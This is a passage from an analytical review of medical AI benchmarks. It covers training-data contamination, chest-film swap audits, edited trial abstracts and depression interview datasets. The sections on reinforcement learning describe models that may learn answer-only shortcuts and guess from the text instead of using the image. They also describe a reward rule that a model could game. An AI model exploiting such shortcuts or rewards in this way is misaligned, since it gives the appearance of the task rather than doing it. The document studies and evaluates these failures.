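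That conclusion is too strong. Many of the models answered the same newer cases, so a harder batch would have lowered most of their scores together. The newer cases may also have required newer medical knowledge. When the researchers let six models look up medical literature for cases from January 2026, all six improved. GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, still below its 39.2% on the full set. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, which matched its full-set score. Looking up medical facts would not restore a memorised answer, so missing knowledge must explain at least part of the drop.

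Some benchmarks add new items regularly. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses recent case reports and is updated twice a year. The best of 26 models had a case accuracy of 35.7%. Without a comparison with older cases of similar difficulty, a low score like this can't show how much memorisation contributed to high scores on other benchmarks.

Using newer material also doesn't prevent a model from answering through prior knowledge or wording cues. A model can still use what it already knows to answer a question written this month about where CpG islands lie, and new statements written under the old instructions repeat the old cues. Even a trial published after the training cut-off may have a predictable result.

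### Searching the training data

When a model's training data are public, researchers can search them for benchmark items. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at each word, and checks what share of the pieces appear in the data. It calls a question clean if fewer than 20% of its pieces appear, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious if the share is in between.

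The amount of overlap found depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the paper on Google's Med-PaLM 2, counts a question as overlapping only if the training data contain the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. Most BioASQ questions are much shorter than that, so the search would miss a question if a single word were changed.

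A looser rule can find overlap almost everywhere. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for matching runs of eight words in Dolma, a public training dataset. They found matches for 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. But a small OLMo model trained only on Dolma scored 31.2% on the MedQA questions they used, where guessing gives 25%, so it had evidently not memorised most of the answers. Some of the matches may be phrases that exam writers often reuse.

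Gallifant and colleagues also replaced generic drug names with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil. Accuracy fell by 4% on average across the models they tested, although the larger models could match over 97% of the name pairs when asked directly. They suggest that memorisation may be responsible. The small OLMo model's results don't support this. Its score fell by three points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions with 34% overlap, but did not fall on MedQA, which has 99% overlap. If memorisation were responsible, the score should have fallen more on MedQA, although it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

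A search of training data can also find an item's source rather than the item itself. In the training data of an earlier OLMo model, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found text from 71% to 72% of the source passages in ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% for MNLI. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer statements that people had written for the benchmarks. They then tested whether models handled damaged items better when the training data contained the source passage. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

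PubMedQA has a more serious form of this problem because each item's source article also contains the conclusion that determines the label. To keep such articles out of training, *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) removes any text that shares 13 consecutive words with an item's question, context or answer. Searching for the label itself would not identify these articles, because "yes" and "no" appear in almost every document.

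Searches for exact text miss reworded copies of benchmark questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data as material that can still help a model answer the questions after developers have removed the originals. Image searches can mistake different chest films for copies because many look alike. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that people had to inspect the matches because a similarity score alone could not separate copies from images that merely resemble each other.

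### Asking a model to reproduce the item

Most leading developers keep their training data private, so researchers also look for memorised items by testing whether a model can fill in missing parts. These tests can easily mislead. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word from each sentence pair, Qwen3.8-27B recovered it 43% to 70% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy them. When the hidden word appeared only once, the model recovered it 23% to 35% of the time.

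In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model reconstructed 26.8% and the weakest 9.3%, as judged by another model. The models' accuracy averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Memorisation could produce this gap, but it could also arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to guess from their options.

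Their follow-up checks suggest that the models were guessing rather than recalling the questions. A language model acting as reviewer examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and ordinary textbook associations. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is weak evidence, because the models had been instructed not to invent patient details. In a stronger check, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to finish it. Naming the benchmark made almost no difference to how closely their completions matched the original wording.

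The reconstruction test can't work on PubMedQA because every question has the same options. The study's results still show that the models clearly hadn't memorised the whole test, though they may have memorised some items. The best model scored 81.6% on the 500 public test questions, barely above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023, and a model that had memorised the labels should do much better. All twelve models also missed the same 42 questions. One of these asks whether a standard disability scale is enough to measure recovery from stroke. The label is yes, and all twelve answered no. A model that had memorised the labels would reproduce even the doubtful ones.

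### Is answering from knowledge a fair route?

Many clinicians would object to treating knowledge as a shortcut. Patients want a doctor who knows that a treatment works without having to look it up each time. Knowledge also protects doctors from weak research. A single abstract may report a chance result, and a doctor would be wrong to believe it over twenty years of contrary evidence. On this view, a model that answers BioASQ questions without the snippets has shown competence, and marking it down would favour models that know less.

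The objection is right about tests of knowledge. If a benchmark claims to measure a model's knowledge of biology, it should reward recalling where CpG islands lie, and its makers could leave out the snippets. But BioASQ's answering phase is meant to test whether a system can answer from the literature it receives. If a model keeps 89% of its above-chance performance without that literature, its score is very weak evidence that it can use the literature.

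The difference is clearer when the question is about one study, as in PubMedQA. If a trial finds no benefit from a drug, it may still be reasonable to believe that the drug works, but not to report that the trial found a benefit. Answers on this test should be based on the study's findings, even when there is good reason to believe something else about the drug.

The objection is even weaker for questions about a patient, because the answer depends on facts that general knowledge can't supply. Errors on LiveMedBench suggest that models need testing on how they use such facts. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models. Gaps in knowledge accounted for at most about 8%, while 35% to 48% came from failing to take the patient's circumstances into account. A benchmark that a model can pass using general knowledge alone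 would miss most of these failures.

A reading test can still require medical knowledge. A reader needs to know what atrial fibrillation is to understand the statin study, and which drugs are statins to recognise the treated group. That knowledge helps a model interpret the evidence, whereas knowing the reputation of statins lets it answer without using the evidence. Likewise, the ending "-pril" is a fair clue in a question about a drug's class, but not in a question about whether a particular trial of that drug found more side effects.

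## Changing the medical image while the question stays the same

A model that receives no X-ray often gives a default answer, so a test that removes the image partly measures that default. The PSF-Med Leaderboard reports results on 500 difficult yes-or-no questions about chest films from a Boston hospital. When the models received only the text, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed 62% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 changed 28%. When they received another patient's film instead, they changed 32% and 28%. Most of the gap in the text-only test came from GPT-5.6 Sol's default, not from a greater reliance on the films, since it answered yes to 72% of the questions with the original film and to only 17% without a film.

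In an *evidence swap*, researchers keep the question but replace the evidence, such as a medical image, with other evidence of the same kind. The model still receives an ordinary image, and researchers who know what it shows also know whether the answer should change. For example, when asked about fluid around the lungs, a model that uses the image should answer yes for a patient who has it and no for one who doesn't. Removing the image shows only whether the answer changes, while a swap can show whether it changes in the right direction. This requires labels for the new images, which the leaderboard mostly lacks, so the correct answer was known to reverse in only 49 of the 500 swaps.

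### Same-label and opposite-label swaps

Lotfinia and colleagues used labelled swaps to audit eight systems on their 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest films. Five process both images and text, and two are language models that received only the question. The eighth is a simple classifier that received only the film. It applies logistic regression to features extracted by RAD-DINO, an image-processing network.

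In 1,852 of the questions, the system has to decide whether a finding is present. For each of these, Lotfinia and colleagues drew two replacement films from other patients, one with the same label for that finding and one with the opposite label. They then took the questions that a system had originally answered correctly and calculated two rates:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
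- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage of correct answers that change after the opposite-label swap.

The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) combines them:

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Suppose a system answers 100 questions correctly. After the same-label swap, it changes 22 answers that should have stayed the same. After the opposite-label swap, it flips 54 answers, as it should. The premium is 54 − 22 = 32. Without the subtraction, a system that often changed its answers at random would get credit for it.

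The two swaps produce 200 new test items, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each original question. The system got 78 + 54 = 132 of them right, or 66%. The premium is 32 points, twice the 16-point gap between that score and the 50% expected from guessing.

A system that always answers yes keeps all 100 answers after the first swap and flips none after the second, so its premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. A system that always answers yes about one finding and no about another also has a premium of 0, because its answer never depends on the film. If a system changes 15% of its answers at random after either swap, its premium is 15 − 15 = 0. As with paired questions, any premium above zero has to come from the evidence. Unlike that method, this one works even on a benchmark where every label is yes, because the swaps create the pairs.

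### Image users, ignorers and one unstable model

Lotfinia and colleagues set the rule for grouping the systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if the 95% interval for its premium lies above zero. It "ignores the image" if neither swap changes any correct answer. Any other system is "unstable".

| System | Answers kept, same label (UAR) | Answers flipped, opposite label (OFR) | Premium (SSP) | Group |
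|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (film only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
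| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |

The two language models were certain to be in the last group because they never received the films. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that did receive them, answered yes to every question.

Mistral-Small-4-119B's results show why the audit needed both swaps. Most of the original films showed the finding, so most of the opposite-label replacements did not, and always answering no would have scored 59.5% after that swap. Mistral-Small-4-119B, which had answered no to over 90% of the original questions about findings, scored 59.6% against the new films' labels. That was close to the range of 59.9% to 68.7% for the models that used the image.

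Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that the image users keep about half of their correct answers when the new film has the opposite label. The replacement is a new case, and a system that reads films badly will get many new cases wrong, so this result does not mean that they ignore the film half the time. Qwen3-VL-32B's balanced accuracy on the original questions about findings was 62.3%, 12.3 points above guessing. Doubling that gives 24.6, close to its premium of 22.7. The premium therefore adds little to balanced accuracy on a question set with both labels. It is more useful for a benchmark with lopsided labels, because the swaps supply the missing cases.

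### Noise, a cat and no image

The audit also tested the systems with the medical image removed, or replaced with a fixed square of random noise or a photograph of a cat. With the noise or the cat, the three multimodal systems that use the image answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, the ones where the answer had been no. Their accuracy in these conditions depended on the share of questions whose correct answer was no, so it doesn't measure how they use a real film.

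The results also depended on what replaced the medical image. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers when it received no image, far more than it kept with noise. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about a finding when it had no image, and its usual response when given the cat photograph was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

### How a model without films reached 55%

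MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on the whole question set. LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, which received the films, scored 47.9% and 46.6%. The text-only model's score varied widely with the mix of labels:

| Questions | MedGemma-27B-text | Always yes | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,548 | 55.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| 452 from MS-CXR (finding always present) | 91.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,400 from MIMIC-CXR | 46.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% |

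The model answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It therefore scored well where every finding was present, but on the MIMIC-CXR questions it did no better than if it had always answered yes. Its balanced accuracy over all 1,852 questions about findings was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Even the 55.3% is generous, because Lotfinia and colleagues left non-answers out of their scores. The model declined to answer 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences and asked for the image instead. Counting all its non-answers as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%, which is below the 52.0% from always answering no but above the scores of the two weakest multimodal models.

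For a fairer comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues selected 1,976 *image-necessary* questions, whose correct answer depends on the image. These are all 1,400 questions from MIMIC-CXR, 456 report sentences with an error such as a wrong location or severity, and 120 correct sentences. They left out the 452 questions whose answer is always yes and 120 sentences whose only error was a typo or a similar-sounding word.

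On the image-necessary questions, Gemma-4-26B had the best balanced accuracy of the multimodal models, at 63.4%. It scored 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text on the questions both answered (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9). Compared with the same text model, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 7.7 points higher and MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 4.6 points higher. The RAD-DINO classifier, which can answer only the questions about findings, scored 16.5 points higher. The films evidently contained more usable information than any of the multimodal models extracted.

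Lotfinia and colleagues chose these questions by how they were built, without checking that each was hard to answer from its text. MedGemma-27B-text did slightly better than chance on them, entirely because of the report sentences, so the wording of some planted errors may reveal them without the image. On those sentences, Gemma-4-26B's raw accuracy was 28.8 points higher than the text-only model's, but raw accuracy is misleading here because most of the sentences contain an error and so have the answer no. The two models' balanced accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, which is not significant. Gemma-4-26B's overall lead therefore depends on the questions about findings.

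The models fell into the same groups on a second set of 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The models that used the image had premiums between 26.3 and 51.5, while Mistral-Small-4-119B had a premium of 0.8. MedGemma-27B-text scored 47.1%, below the 52.9% it would have scored by always answering no.

### Hiding the region that shows the finding

A positive premium shows that a system's answers depend on something that differs between patients with and without the finding. That could be the finding itself or something that often accompanies it, such as a breathing tube or another disease.

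To test this more directly, Lotfinia and colleagues used the 452 films on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. Since any black rectangle might disturb a model, they also blacked out a region of equal size elsewhere. In one version this region was in a far corner of the film, and in the other it was usually the mirror image of the box on the opposite side of the chest.

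Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the marked region was hidden and 9.6% when the matched region was hidden. On the films it answered under every condition, the difference was 19.8 points. The corresponding difference was 18.2 points for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.5 for the RAD-DINO classifier. All four intervals lie above zero, so the marked region mattered to each system.

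The size of the effect is a poor measure of how much a system uses the film. The RAD-DINO classifier has no source of information other than the film, yet hiding the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Signs of disease often extend beyond the box. When two radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. Radiologists also answered 100 of the questions with the box hidden, and two of them changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. On the same films, the multimodal models that use the image fell between these two figures.

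Image use also differed by finding. After the opposite-label swap, the four image users changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). A hospital that knew only a model's overall premium would miss this weakness.

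High confidence did not indicate that a correct answer depended on the marked region. Every system that used the image had lower average confidence on the correct answers that changed when that region was hidden. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the average was 82.3% on those answers and 93.5% on the ones that stayed the same. Part of this gap probably arises simply because a small disturbance can more easily flip an answer given with 55% confidence than one given with 99%. The systems were no less confident in their wrong answers, with averages ranging from 80.7% to 98.0%.

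Mistral-Small-4-119B's probabilities contained a weak signal that did not appear in its answers. Within each finding, it gave slightly higher probabilities of yes to films that showed the finding, for an AUC of 56.9%. The text-only MedGemma-27B-text scored exactly 50.0%. Pooling all the questions reverses their order, with Mistral-Small-4-119B at 46.2% and MedGemma-27B-text at 58.8%, because a pooled AUC also reflects differences between questions.

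### Comparison with radiologists

On the balanced set of 200 films, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while no system exceeded 73.0%. Most of the gap came from false alarms. The systems that used the image detected the finding in 73% to 95% of the films that showed it, much like the radiologists' 86% and 90%. But they also answered yes for 40% to 49% of the films without it, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists.

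A second set of 80 films, all with the finding present, gives a different ranking. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without being given the films, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes. Any comparison that leaves out patients without the disease can rank such models above doctors.

A summary of the June 2026 version of the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues said the image-using models reached radiologist-level performance. In the current version, however, every system was significantly less accurate than both radiologists on the balanced set. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists viewed the films at more than twice the width and height that the systems received. All three radiologists are also co-authors of the audit, although they saw no labels or model answers while reading.

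### Noisy labels and unmatched films

The labels came from a program that extracts them from radiologists' reports, and some are doubtful. For pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), the test data had too few films whose reports clearly ruled it out, so all 50 "absent" films came from patients whose reports were uncertain about it. Removing these and 28 similar films changed the main results by at most 2.8 points.

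The films in a swap matched only on the finding in question, so they could differ in view. View is itself a clue to illness because staff usually take portable front-to-back films of sicker patients. On 680 questions where the original and both replacements had the same view, the image users' premiums ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all questions. View may therefore account for some of the apparent image use, although the smaller set also had a different mix of questions.

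All eight systems have openly available weights, partly because the confidence analysis needed the models' probabilities. The image swaps need only the models' answers, so researchers could also run them on closed models. The groupings also apply to only one wording of the prompt. When the prompt no longer asked for a single word, LLaVA-Med-7B gave a usable answer to only 1.5% of the 452 boxed films.

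### Does reinforcement learning weaken image use?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) swapped images to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct final answers. This could teach shortcuts, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the image. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained on medical text questions and another trained on questions with images. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, with the real image, a grey square or the image from another question.

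The version trained with images was more accurate than the original (58.8% against 56.5%), but it changed fewer of its answers when given another item's image (39.8% against 48.2%). Zafar and colleagues conclude that training raised accuracy but weakened the use of images, and that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same did not depend on the image at all.

Neither conclusion is secure. The gain in accuracy is too small to be significant with 400 questions. And an unchanged answer may be correct for both images, for example when the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both images show healthy livers. Because the swaps were random, the researchers did not know which answers should have changed.

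The VQA-RAD results may even point the other way. Training with images reduced the share of changed answers from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy lost by using the wrong image rose from 9 to 17 points. If all 100 questions were yes-or-no, the wrong image turned 26 of the original model's correct answers into errors and 17 of its errors into correct answers, compared with 23 and 6 for the trained model. The trained model changed its answers less often, but a larger share of its changes followed the image.

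On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the version trained only on text scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an article about the study, treats this as a sign that the correct image had become a distraction. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The article also gives a more telling example, in which the text-trained version was asked whether the liver was normal and was given a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. Its answer included a note that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver, but then described the liver as normal.

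A follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), tried to train models directly to use the image. A model earned one point for a correct answer and an extra half-point if its answer changed when a similar-looking image replaced the original. The replacement had to come from an item with a different recorded answer. Accuracy on the four benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, although some training material came from the same benchmarks. The stated rule does not require the two items to share a question, so a model could earn the half-point for changing to a wrong answer.

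By the follow-up's own measure, the new model used images less than the original did, contrary to the study's aim. It gave the same answer to 70% of the questions when it received "shuffled" images, up from 52% for the original. It is unclear what these images were. The first study describes them as images from other items, and the second as the correct image cut into squares and rearranged. But both report the same accuracy, apart from rounding, for the three models they share, so at least one description must be wrong.

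The follow-up's clearest sign of a shortcut comes from removing the image. Without an image, the version trained by reinforcement learning with images scored 54.8%, only four points less than with one, while the original model scored 34.5%. Training may have taught the model to guess well from the text, or only to guess where it would previously have declined to answer.

### Changing the question while the image stays the same

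An earlier kind of test kept the image and changed the question. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) paired questions about something in an image with questions about something that was not there, and gave credit only if a model answered both correctly. On 118 pairs based on VQA-RAD, GPT-4o's score fell from 69.9% for single questions to 55.1% for pairs. On the paper's own larger set, GPT-4o scored 29.3% on questions about medical conditions, where random guessing would score 35.7%. A model can do worse than guessing by favouring one answer. If it always answers yes, it gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs.

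Paraphrase tests change only the wording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and another model checked. A model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two questions mean the same thing. The tested models changed their answers for 3% to 37% of the paraphrases.

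A low flip rate is no evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that always answers yes never flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that consistency and image use can conflict. MedGemma-27B flipped its answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding is present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when given a blank image, the larger model kept the same answer on 85.0% of the questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one.

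The evidence for a general trade-off is thin. A third model, CheXagent, flipped most often (28.1%) but kept more of its answers with a blank image than MedGemma-4B did. The order of the two MedGemma models also reverses on the full set of MIMIC-CXR questions, where the larger model flipped on 10.6% of paraphrases and the smaller on 6.7%.

Models sometimes flip their answers even when the wording stays the same. For PSF-Med's leaderboard, researchers asked GPT-5-mini about 500 difficult MIMIC-CXR questions twice with the same text and image, and it changed 7.5% of its answers. Paraphrasing the questions changed 11.2%, so up to two thirds of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had a combined flip rate of 8.4% on paraphrases of the hardest questions from three datasets. Those models had no repeated run, so it is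 unclear how much of that rate the paraphrases caused.

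## Changing the written evidence while the question stays the same

Written evidence allows a more precise test than swapping one patient's chest film for another's. Two films differ in much besides the finding, whereas in a text a researcher can change just the number or sentence that settles the question. The edit may reverse the correct answer, leave it unchanged or make it impossible to determine, and a model that uses the evidence should respond accordingly.

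### Five edits to one abstract

Suppose a benchmark asks "Does ibuprofen relieve period pain?" and supplies this invented abstract:

> We gave 200 women with period pain either ibuprofen or a placebo. After two hours, the pain had at least halved in 68 of the 100 women who took ibuprofen and in 35 of the 100 who took the placebo (p < 0.001). The women attended three clinics between 2018 and 2020.

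The correct answer is yes, which most models would probably also give without the abstract. A researcher could edit the item in five ways:

| Edit | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the result | 68 and 35 trade places | No |
| Swap the intervention | "Ibuprofen" becomes the made-up word "blirbex" in both the question and the abstract | Yes |
| Delete the decisive sentence | The second sentence disappears | Cannot tell |
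| Add a denial | "Ibuprofen relieved pain no better than the placebo" follows the second sentence | Cannot tell, because the abstract contradicts itself |
| Make an irrelevant edit | "2018 and 2020" becomes "2015 and 2017" | Yes |

Reversing the result gives the clearest test, because the abstract and the model's prior knowledge support different answers. Exchanging the two counts also keeps the p-value correct. If the researcher instead changed 68 to 36 and left "p < 0.001" in place, the p-value would be wrong, and the model might have good reason to disregard the abstract.

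If "blirbex" replaces "ibuprofen" in both the question and the abstract, knowing about ibuprofen no longer helps, but the answer is still yes, so a model that tends to say yes would pass. If the name changes only in the abstract, the abstract can no longer answer the question, because a trial of blirbex doesn't show whether ibuprofen works.

If the researcher deletes the evidence, the question needs a third answer option, because a model that must choose yes or no can only guess. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) similarly made multiple-choice questions unanswerable by removing the correct option. Adding a denial to an abstract that still reports the trial's result makes the abstract contradict itself. If the researcher deletes the result first, the contradiction is gone and the correct answer is no.

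The irrelevant edit is a control, like the same-label swap of chest films. It changes two numbers and keeps the length the same, as the reversal does. A program that always answers yes would get the intervention swap and the irrelevant edit right and the other three wrong, so the edits work best together.

Researchers edit patient cases in the same way. *MedEinst* (2026) pairs cases with identical symptoms that differ in one past illness, such as a collapsed lung versus a blood clot in a deep vein. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes edits to details that shouldn't matter. In some hernia cases, removing the entries about skin and rashes moved a model away from skin and allergic diseases and back towards the hernia. A change after an irrelevant edit can therefore come from a fault in how a model weighs evidence, as well as from ordinary variation between runs.

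*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports how often a model's diagnosis changes when researchers reorder the evidence or insert redundant text. Two runs that both end without a diagnosis count as agreement, so a model that never gave a diagnosis would look perfectly stable.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

One large set of edits starts from MedEvidence, a dataset introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews. The model receives the trials that the reviewers used, as abstracts or full articles, and has to combine them itself, whereas Wang and Chen's Cochrane questions came with the review's own abstract, which states the conclusion.

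Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. The possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". One question compares a device placed through a catheter with medical therapy for preventing stroke, and its answer is "no difference".

Three annotators checked that the supplied trials were enough to answer each question. At least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis had to come from trials whose text gave numbers for both groups and statistical details of the difference between them. Polzak and colleagues included these trials in both of their prompts, so the scores don't measure how well a model could do by recalling the published review.

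The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% correctly (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Extra training on medical text didn't help and usually lowered the score.

DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where every trial agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike experts, can't judge the quality of evidence. But they measured agreement by giving DeepSeek V3 one trial at a time and checking whether it reached the review's answer. If the model reaches that answer from each trial alone, it will very likely reach it from all of them together, so part of the gap comes from how they measured agreement. Low agreement also doesn't imply poor trials, because several small trials can each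 be inconclusive and still show a clear benefit when reviewers pool them.

### Nonsense words, bowling balls and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, turned MedEvidence into a test called MedCounterFact. They kept the 203 questions with a definite answer: "no difference" for 46.3%, "lower" for 27.6% and "higher" for 26.1%. In each question and its trials, they replaced the treatment with four kinds of substitute:

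- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment for something else, such as insulin;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card;
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin, sometimes marked "toxic dose".

This produced 809 edited items. The edits changed none of the results, so a model that follows the trials should give the original answer. Mo and colleagues call the share of such answers the *evidence adherence rate*. They also offered "uncertain" as a fourth answer, though it was never the original label.

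The nine models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and several with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Each model received the question alone, the question with the trials, and the trials with an instruction either to be sceptical or to act as an experienced Cochrane reviewer. The models answered once by choosing a label and once in free text, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted to a label. Human annotators agreed with these labels in 93% of 70 sampled answers.

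With only the question, models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. When given the trials, they mostly gave the original answer, about as often for poisons as for nonsense words. The sceptical instruction helped only a little. Even with it, the substitutes raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. A check of 1,600 sampled outputs found no refusals.

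The models' written reasoning sometimes included a doubt, such as that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. Another output described a SIM card as some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material, and a third just subtracted the standard group's percentage from the "ladder" group's. When models were given the trials, up to 80% of their outputs about toxic substances contained no indication of a problem.

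Mo and colleagues also tracked how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" as it read an edited trial. They trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from household objects using these representations. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled the toaster a treatment. Random sentences from other trials, with "toaster" inserted at intervals, did not have this effect. The model had evidently picked up the toaster's role from how the trial described it.

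### When refusing may be the better answer

If a trial reports that mustard gas lowered the death rate, a model that answers "lower" has shown that it read the trial. A doctor would suspect a misprint or fraud. Either response can be reasonable, but only following the trial raises the adherence rate, so Mo and colleagues warn that a higher rate isn't always better.

The multiple-choice instructions give a model reason to follow the trials, because they define "higher" to mean that the evidence shows a higher or better outcome. A model that chooses "higher" is therefore reporting the evidence accurately, not recommending mustard gas. The free-text version has no such definition and is closer to a patient's question, so uncritical answers are more worrying there.

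Refusals and expressions of doubt make it harder to tell from the test whether a model used the evidence. A model may answer "uncertain" because it ignored the trials or because it read them and rightly rejected them. Training a model to be more cautious about poisons could therefore lower its adherence rate without making it worse at interpreting evidence.

The nonsense words largely avoid this conflict, because a model has no particular reason to reject an unfamiliar treatment. Results for the nonsense words are the better measure of reading, and results for poisons belong in a separate measure of judgement. A benchmark could also include one question about what the trials of each toxic item reported and another about whether anyone should believe them. A careful model could then report the result and reject it in the same answer.

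A model might answer even the nonsense items from memory, because the edit never changes the correct answer. It could recognise a trial from its other details, work out the original treatment and recall the review's conclusion. Reversing the results as well would make that strategy fail.

In one printed example, the edited question was whether the risk of HIV transmission or death was lower with "Mustard gas to 14 weeks" than with two antiviral drugs, one of them zidovudine. GPT-5-mini, which was given no trials, answered as though the question were about giving mothers zidovudine from about 14 weeks. Mo and colleagues suspect that strong prior knowledge overrode the question's wording. The clumsy edit probably also made the original treatment easier to infer, since it left in both the timing and the name of the drug.

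### Correct answers that the interview does not support

Some benchmark items already lack the evidence needed to answer them, like the abstract with its decisive sentence missing. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a model reads an interview and predicts that the person has no sleep disturbance. The model earns a point because the prediction matches the person's recorded symptom score, even though the interview never mentions sleep.

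EviDial contains 382 interviews about depression. The main analysis covers 343 patients and volunteers and eight symptoms for each, which gives 2,744 person-symptom pairs. For each pair, the evidence in the interview is *absent*, *partial*, *conflicting* or *sufficient*. A statement counts only if it is about the person being assessed and the period in question, so "My mother can't sleep at all" doesn't count. A complaint that the speaker later takes back doesn't count either.

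A panel of language models rated the evidence, and a statistical model combined their votes. Evidence was absent or partial for 82.8% of the combinations. In PDCH, a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, 74.1% of combinations had sufficient evidence, compared with 1.9% in E-DAIC, a set of English interviews about distress. The two sets differ in language, symptom scale and preparation, so it's unclear which difference contributes most to the gap.

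Xu and colleagues then tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-plus on 87 combinations, using four kinds of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, 69.2% to 96.9% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the interview. With the simplest prompt, each model got 52 predictions right. All three were right on the same 42 combinations. Of those, only eight had sufficient evidence for the answer, and another six had sufficient evidence for the opposite answer.

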